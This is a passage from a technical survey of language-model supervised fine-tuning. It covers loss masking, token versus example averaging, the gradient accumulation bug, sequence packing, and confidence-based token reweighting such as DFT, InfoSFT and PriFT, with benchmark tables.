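| 32B | ordinary | 48.8 | 51.8 |

A difference of two points is only about ten problems on this benchmark, but masking helped in all four comparisons.

Other teams apply the idea to larger or smaller pieces of text. *Agentic-R1* (2025) masks the segments before a trajectory switches from incorrect to correct reasoning, along with any code that failed to run. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer within a single response and trains on the critique and correction that follow. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) deliberately collects trajectories with mistakes and recoveries. It gives a stronger model hints drawn from failed attempts, keeps the new attempts that recover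 and succeed, and removes the hints before training the smaller model.

*DWIM* (2025) reports a much larger gain for a model that answers questions about images with the help of tools. Accuracy on the GQA benchmark rose from 54.8% with ordinary SFT to 69.3% with training only on effective actions. But the method also changed the task by hiding one action at a time and having the model fill it in with the later steps visible. Hiding actions at random gave 65.1%, so choosing the effective ones added only about 4 of the 14.5 points gained. On a second benchmark, SugarCREPE, choosing them added 11 of the 16 points gained.

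All these methods depend on recognising which steps were wrong. SWE-Lego's search finds only mistakes that produce an error message. If an agent edits the wrong file and the program still runs, the edit keeps its mask of 1, and the model trains on it as if it were correct.

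## How averaging and packing change the weight of each example

The loss mask determines which tokens count, and the training program then combines their losses into one number. Depending on how it combines them, a 10-token answer can have as much influence as a 90-token answer or only a ninth as much. Developers often change this balance without noticing when they adjust settings that seem to affect only memory or speed.

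### Two ways to average

Suppose a batch contains M examples, and example i has N_i response tokens with a total loss of S_i. Token averaging divides the total loss by the total number of tokens. Example averaging takes the mean loss of each example first, then the mean of those means:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i N_i}, \qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \frac{S_i}{N_i}.$$

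If a batch contains a 10-token response with a mean loss of 2.0 and a 90-token response with a mean loss of 1.0, token averaging gives (20 + 90) / 100 = 1.1, and example averaging gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5. Under example averaging, each token in the short response has nine times the weight of a token in the long one.

Square averaging is a compromise that weights each token by one over the square root of its response's length. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports using it to avoid a bias towards shorter or longer sequences. The table compares the three rules for these two responses.

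| Rule | Average loss | Short response's share of the weight | Weight of a short-response token relative to a long-response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token averaging | 1.10 | 10% | 1 |
| Square averaging | 1.25 | 25% | 3 |
| Example averaging | 1.50 | 50% | 9 |

Hugging Face's advice to balance a mixture by tokens therefore assumes token averaging.

### The gradient accumulation error

A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into micro-batches, processes them one at a time, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. The update should be the same as if the program had processed the whole batch at once.

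Until October 2024, Hugging Face's training software and several other programs averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those means. If the two responses above were in separate micro-batches, the loss was 1.5 instead of 1.1. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the program should instead divide the total loss across all micro-batches by their total number of trained tokens. The program must therefore count those tokens in every micro-batch before it computes the first loss.

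With one example per micro-batch, the error had the same effect as example averaging. With several, it matched neither rule, because an example's weight depended on which others shared its micro-batch. In a micro-batch of two, a ten-token answer got half the weight if the other answer also had ten tokens, but 1% if the other had 1,000.

Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit Zhaofeng with first finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it. An earlier report on GitHub illustrated the error with two samples, of 11 and 101 tokens, but the site marked the report as stale after a period without activity.

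The error was easy to miss because training ran normally and the loss still fell. A popular explanation for the difference in loss was rounding, since adding many gradients does introduce small errors. The calculation had also been harmless in pretraining, according to Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. Pretraining programs fill every sequence with text and train on all of it, so each micro-batch has the same number of trained tokens and the two ways of averaging give the same result.

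To test the rounding explanation, Daniel and Michael Han kept the total batch size at 16 and varied the micro-batch size. More accumulation steps gave a higher training loss, but the loss curves matched once they removed the division by the number of tokens. They also measured the distance between the trained LoRA weights and those from a run without accumulation. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068, while faulty accumulation produced distances of 0.0196 to 0.0286.

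Faulty accumulation can give a lower loss than the full batch. If the 10-token response had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90-token response 2.0, the faulty average would be 1.5 and the correct one 1.9. Their post claims that the faulty loss is always higher, but its proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which gives shorter sequences a higher loss per token.

Training on several GPUs causes the same problem even without accumulation. Each GPU averages over the tokens in its own part of the batch, and the program then averages the results across GPUs. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024) fixes this by collecting the token counts from all GPUs before dividing, which adds a communication step that can slow training. muellerzr treats the step as optional because fixing accumulation alone already brought the results much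 closer.

The error can still return. According to Hugging Face's current guide, *Gradient accumulation*, a developer who writes a custom loss function must include the total token count in it. Otherwise, the software divides by the number of accumulation steps, so a function that returns a mean repeats the error. Limozin and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, the error was still present in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, two other popular training programs.

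To measure the effect of the averaging error, they also finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, using three runs per setting. Correcting the average raised the mean benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1 when a separate error was discarding most of the accumulated gradients, and from 53.4 to 54.0 without that error. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, whereas the separate error lowered the score by about five points. Correcting the average did make the training loss less erratic. The averaging error might do more harm on a dataset that mixes one-word answers with essays than on this one, which contains only worked solutions.

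### When equal weight per example makes sense

In NHacker Next's *Bugs in LLM Training*, an online discussion of the correction, one commenter called the old behavior "a feature, not a bug" because it gave every example equal weight. Another replied that this isn't really a choice, since weighting tokens equally maximises the probability of the data. The reply is mathematically correct, because the sum of the token losses is the negative log probability of all the responses. But a developer may have good reason to weight examples equally, for example if a one-line refusal matters as much as a long essay. The better argument against the old behavior is that it gave examples equal weight only when each micro-batch held a single example.

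*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) deliberately used the same calculation. It divided batches of 256 examples into groups, averaged over tokens within each group and then averaged the groups. The model scored 74.7 on AlpacaEval with 32 examples per group and 67.6 with four, which is closer to example averaging. According to the paper, example averaging can help on tasks such as classification but biases models towards short answers, while token averaging usually makes answers longer. AlpacaEval's judge is known to score longer answers higher, so length may explain part of the seven-point gap.

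Token averaging seems better for training models to write long texts. *LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to write more than 10,000 words, found that example averaging gave worse results on long outputs because each token in a long response had very little influence. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that weighting tokens equally was also generally better on its early data mixtures. Models trained with different software had performed differently, and its developers traced most of the gap to the averaging error. They switched to summing the token losses instead of averaging them, and adjusted the learning rate accordingly.

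Developers can also use both rules in turn. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two stages of SFT. The first uses token averaging, and the second weights each conversation equally so that long outputs dominate less. The second stage also added longer data and used a smaller batch, so we can't tell from the final model how much the change of rule contributed.

Even a correct token average weights tokens equally only within a batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that when a batch has fewer trained tokens, its loss is divided by a smaller number, so each token counts more. Dividing every batch's loss by the same constant avoids this, and so does summing the token losses, as in *Tulu 3*. Lambert describes a similar option for reinforcement learning, dividing by a fixed maximum length. With Adam, the effect on the model's weights is harder to predict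 because Adam rescales each update.

### How packing works

Padding the shorter examples in a batch can waste a lot of computation. If four examples have 3,000, 600, 300 and 100 tokens, padding them all to 3,000 uses 12,000 positions for 4,000 tokens of text. Packing puts all four into one sequence of 4,000 tokens.

The simplest method, random packing, joins all the examples into one long string and cuts it into pieces of the maximum length. A cut can separate an answer from its question. Greedy packing avoids most such cuts by starting with the longest examples and filling the remaining space with shorter ones. Hugging Face's TRL library uses a version called best-fit decreasing.

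Unless the program prevents it, tokens in the second example can attend to the first, an unrelated conversation that won't be there when someone uses the model. The loss mask doesn't prevent this, because masked tokens stay in the input. The attention mask has to limit each token to earlier tokens in its own example. *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving the attention software a list of where each example starts and ends. This also saves computation, removing about 40% of the token pairs in the example above.

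*Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) introduced a mask for BERT that blocks attention between examples packed into the same sequence, and notes that GPT-3's developers left out such masking to save computation. Experiments with SFT suggest that leaving it out isn't always harmful. *Mixture-of-Instructions* (2024) found that attention across example boundaries made a model worse at complex reasoning but could make it better at code and mathematics. *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) packs related examples together so that they give each other useful context.

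*Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer failure when packing 200,000 single-turn conversations. The packed sequences looked like conversations with unrelated turns, and Llama 3 8B did much worse on a mathematics benchmark that puts worked examples in the prompt. The model had perhaps learned to ignore earlier text. The score recovered when 2.5% to 5% of the data was real multi-turn conversations. A second single-turn dataset caused no drop, so the effect depends on the data. Stopping attention at the boundaries between examples remains the safer default, because it makes packed training match ordinary training on separate examples.

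Packing can also bring back the averaging error. Suppose one packed sequence contains a single question about a book, with a 200-token answer, and another contains 20 short chats, each with a 200-token answer. If the program averages the loss within each sequence and then across the two, the book question gets half the weight and each chat gets a fortieth. The book question counts 20 times as much as a chat only because its prompt is long, even though the loss mask excludes the prompt.

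Bai and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the losses so that every example had equal weight. On their benchmark of 50 questions about long documents, scored from 1 to 10, ChatGLM3-6B rose from 5.76 to 6.21 and Llama 2 7B from 5.89 to 6.10. Results on other tasks were mixed. The gain may be partly noise. The runs without packing appear to have processed one example per GPU at a time, which would also have given every example equal weight, but they scored only 5.87 and 5.95.

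### Packing or fewer updates

Packing also changes what the batch size means. A batch size of 128 means 128 examples per update without packing, but with packing it means 128 full sequences, each of which may contain dozens of examples. One pass through the data then takes far fewer updates.

The SmolLM3 team compared training with and without packing over one pass through its baseline dataset. Hugging Face reports that packing raised throughput by a factor of three to five and put up to 33 times as many tokens into each update. However, at a batch size of 128, the model trained with packing did significantly worse on IFEval and some other benchmarks. Average performance fell at batch sizes above 32.

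Too few updates could explain the drop at larger batch sizes, so this result doesn't show that packing itself is harmful. If the dataset was the early mixture of 96,555 examples, the unpacked run made about 750 updates at a batch size of 128. With 33 times as many tokens per update, the packed run would have made only about 23 at the same batch size. At a batch size of 32, it would have made about 90.

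To isolate the effect of packing, an experiment has to keep the number of examples per update the same. Bai and colleagues did this by comparing batches of eight packed sequences, each holding about 12 examples, with batches of 96 separate examples. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, ChatGLM3-6B scored 5.64 with packing and 5.61 with ordinary training, and Llama 2 7B scored 5.58 and 5.52. On the long-document questions, packing without the rescaled loss scored about 0.1 points lower for both models. Packing took less than half the training time, so most of the speed gain doesn't require fewer updates.

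Like the SmolLM3 team, Wang and colleagues left the nominal batch size unchanged, but they got better results with packing. The table shows their scores for Llama 3 8B with a batch size of 128, averaged over six benchmarks. The packed runs used greedy packing.

| Dataset | Examples | Updates, padded | Updates, packed | Score, padded | Score, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | 69,000 | 1,964 | 492 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
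| Tülu | 326,000 | 9,183 | 1,956 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| WildChat, full | 652,000 | 18,340 | 4,780 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Open-source mixture | 1.2 million | 33,064 | 5,104 | 54.3 | 55.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater variety of contexts in packed sequences. Fewer updates could also explain them, because four passes with thousands of small updates may have overtrained the padded models. The results probably conflict with SmolLM3's because of a difference in scale. Packing cut the number of updates in Wang and colleagues' experiments by a factor of four to six, but even the smallest dataset still had almost 500 updates.

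Hugging Face recommends packing for large datasets and suggests that developers consider turning it off for small ones. Developers can instead keep packing and reduce the nominal batch size. If a packed sequence holds 33 times as many tokens as an average example, four packed sequences contain about as much text as 128 separate examples. The run then makes about as many updates as it would without packing, and still avoids most of the padding.

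## Weighting tokens by the model's own confidence

Even when the averaging rule counts every token once, the standard loss makes tokens to which the model assigns low probability change it far more than others. Since 2025, many researchers have tried to correct this by weighting each token's loss according to the model's predictions. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the best-known method, raised some models' mathematics scores by more than 13 points over ordinary SFT. On questions of housing law, models scored about the same after DFT as before it.

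### The push on each token

Under the standard loss, training pushes up the score of a correct token with probability p, and the gradient on that score has size 1 − p, as in the first worked example. The score is the number that the model converts into a probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by p. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient's size becomes p(1 − p).

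| Probability of the correct token | Push under the standard loss | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DFT therefore trains a very unlikely token as weakly as one the model already predicts with near certainty. The program must treat the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise it would minimise −p log p, which lowers the probability of any correct token that starts below about 0.37.

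Wu and colleagues show that DFT has the same gradient as maximising p instead of its logarithm. In the earlier example, where one of ten copies of "What is 2+2?" had the answer "5", the standard loss gave "5" a probability of 0.1. Maximising the average probability gives "4" a probability of 1. This removes the error, but it would also remove a good answer that was in the minority.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

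Wu and colleagues arrived at the multiplier by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples its own responses y to a prompt x, and gets a reward of 1 if a response matches the demonstration y* exactly and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

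where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y. This is the usual reinforcement learning gradient with an extra factor of 1/π. If the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, that one match counts 1,000 times. Wu and colleagues regard this factor as a distortion that destabilises training and encourages overfitting, so they cancel it.

The equation is exact, but it doesn't show that the factor is a mistake. The factor makes up for how rarely the model would produce the demonstration, and without it, the model would learn almost nothing from a response it would never write. The reward also counts only one response as correct. DFT doesn't become reinforcement learning in practice, because the text still comes from the dataset and the method applies the correction to single tokens. Weighting by the probability of the whole response, as the derivation suggests, left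 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score at 15.8, compared with 15.9 before training, while weighting by token raised it to 31.6.

The team finetuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per question.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
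| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT also helped with programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 on the HumanEval benchmark before finetuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT.

### What an unlikely token can be

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, discuss a response that begins "The answer is, umm essentially" and ends with a number. "Umm" is noise, "essentially" could be replaced by "basically", and the number may be what the model needs to learn. All three can have the same low probability, so weighting by probability alone would treat them the same. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, make the related point that the standard loss corrects the model most strongly where the data's reliability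 is most in doubt.

Strong models seem to do well in mathematics when finetuning ignores most low-probability tokens. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the standard loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. The model averaged 32.0, compared with 17.0 when trained on all tokens and 32.8 with the DFT objective. So for this model, nearly all of DFT's gain could come from ignoring low-probability tokens.

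Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found the opposite when they finetuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, using only half of the response tokens in each run. Accuracy rose from 31.4% before finetuning to 35.7% when they trained on the half to which the original model assigned lower probability, and fell to 30.6% when they trained on the more likely half.

### Middling confidence and entropy

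In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) argue that training shouldn't push a demonstration's probability all the way to 1, because it is usually one of several good responses. They look for the update that brings the model closest to the expert's distribution over responses, given a fixed limit on how far the model may move. The ideal update raises a response's probability to the level the expert would give it.

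Nobody knows that level for each token, so InfoSFT replaces it with a constant, 0.93. This is roughly the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers. The resulting weight on a token's loss is

$$w(p) = p \cdot \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The weight is 0.07 for a token with a probability of 0.01, 1.29 at 0.5 and 0 at 0.99. The unlikely token's weight relative to that of a token at 0.5 is almost three times what it would be under DFT, though still very small. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes another weight that peaks in a middle band.

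Sabbaghi and colleagues also finetuned models on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. In the table, the first number is accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark when the model always picks its most likely next token. The second is the percentage of problems where at least one of eight sampled answers was correct.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2 / 77.5 | 61.6 / 81.1 | 59.2 / 77.0 | 66.2 / 84.3 |
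| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 / 82.9 | 53.4 / 84.4 | 65.4 / 83.2 | 69.7 / 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 / 20.5 | 24.0 / 57.4 | 15.5 / 29.6 | 27.8 / 58.8 |

InfoSFT did best throughout. DFT did worse than SFT on two of the three models when they always picked the most likely token, and on all three when they had eight attempts. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that DFT makes a model almost deterministic, so random sampling hardly hurts its answers. Wu and colleagues had sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model sometimes picks unlikely tokens. On the same benchmark, with the same learning rate, their Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 43.8 after SFT and 64.9 after DFT. Much of that 21-point lead therefore probably came from how they sampled the answers.

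InfoSFT does less well when the model has to learn an unfamiliar format. The team finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which put the reasoning between special markers. On problems from the AMC competition, the model scored 52.4 after two passes of ordinary SFT, 47.5 after InfoSFT and 38.1 after DFT, compared with 43.7 before finetuning. One pass of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave 50.9. Ordinary SFT can make the new markers likely enough for InfoSFT to give them significant weight.

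Other methods use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. The entropy is about 0.17 if the model gives another token 0.97, but 4.6 if it gives 100 tokens 0.01 each. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT, 2026) calls the first case a "confident conflict" and identifies such tokens as a main source of forgetting. EAFT multiplies each token's loss by a scaled entropy, so the model learns from the second case but very little from the first.

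A confident conflict may come from an error in the data or from correct information that is new to the model. For example, if a model assigns high probability to a company's old address, the new address will conflict with its prediction. The paper's examples of such tokens often involve specific entities as well as noise.

Yu and colleagues combine probability and entropy by comparing the correct token's rank with the rank expected from the spread of the model's predictions. They inserted noise into text and checked how much of it fell among the 10% of tokens that each measure rated most important. The share was 55% with entropy, 40% with probability and still 26% with the combined measure.

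### Weights from the model before finetuning

DFT recomputes its weights as the model changes, so a token's weight rises and falls with its probability. This creates a feedback loop. On held-out medical questions, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found that tokens that started out likely approached a probability of 1, while the least likely ones moved towards 0.

PriFT computes token weights from a frozen copy of the model made before finetuning. One version uses the probability that this copy assigns to the correct token. The other adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the correct one, and keeps the correct token if the total is at least 0.5. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.3 and is the most likely token, the total is 1 and the method keeps it. If another token has a probability of 0.6, the total is 0.4 and the method drops the correct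 token.

The table compares the methods on the mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on four programming benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Method | Mathematics, average of 16 attempts | Mathematics, any of 16 correct | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21.0 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| EAFT | 23.1 | 56.8 | 44.8 |
| PriFT, probability | 39.7 | 68.6 | 55.3 |
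| PriFT, total | 40.7 | 69.6 | 55.2 |

The first version of PriFT differs from DFT only in which copy of the model supplies the probability, yet models trained with it solved many more problems at least once. Freezing the token weights does not by itself explain this, because results dropped substantially when the weights came from a frozen copy that had already been through DFT on 2,000 examples. Computing the weights takes one extra pass over the data without training, which adds about 17% to the computation of a two-pass run.

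The variety that DFT removes matters if reinforcement learning comes next. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 23.2 after SFT and 36.4 after DFT. After the same reinforcement learning, the SFT model averaged 42.7, the DFT model 39.6, and the second version of PriFT 47.7. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, DFT kept a three-point lead over SFT.

### How much the model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in how well pretraining has prepared the model for the domain. They measure this roughly by the average probability the untuned model gives to the correct tokens in the training data. Their third domain is figfont puzzles, which the models had hardly seen. These puzzles consist of words drawn in large letters made from keyboard characters.

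| Domain | Model | Average probability before training | Standard loss | DFT objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.5 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Figfont puzzles | Qwen2.5 7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Figfont puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

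On the puzzles, DFT left Qwen worse than it was before training. A measure of how closely its answers resembled the correct ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2.

The two objectives belong to one family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, which pushes up the correct token with strength p^α(1 − p). As α approaches 0, it becomes the standard loss, and α = 1 gives DFT. Accuracy in mathematics rose as α increased to about 1 and then stayed level. On the puzzles, the best α was 0.1, the lowest tested, and accuracy fell quickly above it.

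The same shift appeared when the team kept the instruction data fixed and changed only the size of the model, which controls for other differences between domains, such as response length. The standard loss did better than DFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but worse with a 14-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues had already noticed DFT's limit on Natural Questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

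### Balancing kinds of token

Heimann and Jacob (2026) weight tokens by their role instead of the model's confidence for documents that mix a few new facts with a lot of set phrasing. In their *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, the responses to a set of housing law questions contain answers, legal citations and standard prose. Citations make up 81% of the response tokens and therefore get 81% of the weight in the standard loss, while the answers get 5%.

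Their method gives a class of n_c tokens the share

$$\frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

of the total weight. Here α = 1 is ordinary SFT and α = 0 gives every class the same share, which would raise the answers from 5% to a third. This applies the idea behind example averaging to the parts of a single response. Another version gives equal weight to each unbroken run of tokens from one class.

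The same housing question can have different answers in different places. The table shows how often a model rated "yes" as more likely for a place where "yes" was the right answer than for one where it wasn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.560 | 0.507 |
| SFT | 0.652 | 0.630 |
| DFT | 0.529 | 0.515 |
| PriFT, probability | 0.644 | 0.670 |
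| PriFT, total | 0.601 | 0.595 |
| Balanced by class | 0.760 | 0.748 |
| Balanced by run of tokens | 0.769 | 0.765 |

Qwen also answered well, scoring 0.768, when the largest classes of surrounding text were removed from the loss. But this model picked the right citation out of ten only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for the model balanced by class.

In a second test, the models had to learn invented drug doses from product labels. Before training, Qwen gave each token of the new dose a typical probability of about 6%. SFT raised this to 34%, while DFT lowered it to about 0.001% and the second version of PriFT lowered it to 0.3%. DFT barely trains on the new numbers, so updates from the rest of the label can lower their probability with little to counteract them.

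Heimann and Jacob tried other ways of dividing the housing data to see whether the roles mattered. Labels from a language model preserved 85% of the gain over SFT, while random runs of tokens with matching lengths preserved 9%. Groups based on the pretrained model's probabilities did no better than random ones, so confidence was a poor guide to which tokens contained the facts.

Balancing only makes sense for short facts inside long standard text, because equal shares would take weight away from an answer that fills most of the response. The main tests score answers supplied to the model. When the models wrote the answers themselves, balancing still helped, but Heimann and Jacob acknowledge that the success rate left room for improvement.

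### Do the gains survive a better baseline?

DFT beat SFT in mathematics at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain its lead. The training data is a bigger problem for the comparison. When they replaced NuminaMath with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and trained for three passes, SFT scored 29.2 and DFT 38.2. DFT still helped, but SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions nearly matched DFT on NuminaMath (31.6).

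Outside mathematics, tuning can account for more of the difference between DFT and SFT. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B to answer in Galician and compared its responses with the original model's. SFT at the usual learning rate won 89% of the comparisons, counting ties as half, against 80% for DFT and 77.5% for SFT at a small learning rate. On other benchmarks, SFT lost 14.3 points at the usual rate and 0.7 at the small one, while DFT gained 2.4. DFT was therefore only slightly better than SFT at the small rate. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, likewise found that well-tuned SFT forgets much less than earlier comparisons suggested.

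There is good evidence that ignoring very unlikely tokens helps strong models that train on ordinary mathematics solutions, though the published gains are probably too large. It also helps in programming, but less consistently. The standard loss is safer for new facts, unfamiliar formats and languages in which the model is weak. PriFT and InfoSFT fix real faults in DFT, but most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code, and PriFT's second version did worse than SFT on both models in the housing test.

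Before choosing a loss, a developer can run the untuned model over the training data and compute the average probability it assigns to the correct tokens. An average near 0.8 makes DFT or one of its successors worth trying, while one near 0.01 rules DFT out. If the facts to be learned are a small part of the text, it is better to compute a separate average for the tokens that state them, because a model can have a high overall average just from predicting the boilerplate well.

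## Training length, learning rate and base model strength

A badly chosen learning rate can make ordinary SFT look worse than a new loss function. Broader claims about what SFT can and can't teach also depend on the training setup. Several well-known results change with longer training, smaller updates or a stronger base model.

### Does SFT only memorise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules they changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to say "left" or "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same Llama 3.2 Vision checkpoint,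 which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows the percentage of games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

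We would expect a score of 1.3% from a model that still answers "north" when the only valid answers are "left" and "right". Every training example followed the same rule, so the model could reach a low loss without reading the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame this kind of fixed prompt for much of the failure. When they varied the prompts in training, SFT generalised well to new versions of the instructions. Adding chains of thought helped with harder problems, and using both matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

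In the card game, reinforcement learning also benefited from a checker, which gave feedback on each answer so the model could try again. Training improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points with ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one. Reinforcement learning could not replace SFT here. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model's rambling answers earned no usable reward.

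### Getting worse before getting better

Ren, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) that some studies stopped training too early. They finetuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought written by Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions whose final answer a program had verified. The standard run made eight passes through the data, with 80 updates per pass. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

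| Updates | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per answer on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 22,700 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 6,700 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 5,400 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 5,300 |

After one full pass over the mathematics data, the model still followed instructions worse than the base model did, but by the end of the fourth pass it followed them better. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on mathematics damages instruction following.

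The last column suggests that part of the early dip came from unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge. The test cut answers off at 32,768 tokens and the average was 22,700, so many must have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. In one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates got stuck on an unmanageable equation until it ran out of tokens. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error, found it with a second method and corrected it.

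The dip and recovery also appeared with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and with training data about programming, but the recovery wasn't always complete. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B fell from 74.5 to 20.1 on MATH500 and then climbed to 92.9, but its IFEval score started at 55.2 and ended at 42.3. InternLM2.5-20B also lost about four points on IFEval.

Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same base model, with the same questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher in programming (55.1 against 44.0) and science (63.3 against 51.2), neither of which was in the training data, which shows that SFT can generalise beyond its training subject. The comparison doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because SFT learned from a stronger model's solutions and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

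### Repeating examples or adding new ones

More training can mean more passes or more examples. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues compared three runs of 640 updates each.

| Distinct examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

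Whether extra data looks worthwhile depends on whether the experimenter fixes the amount of computation or the number of passes. With a batch size of 32, eight passes over 2,500 examples clearly beat one pass over 20,000, though both runs processed the same amount of text. When both runs made eight passes, the larger dataset gave better results but took eight times the computation.

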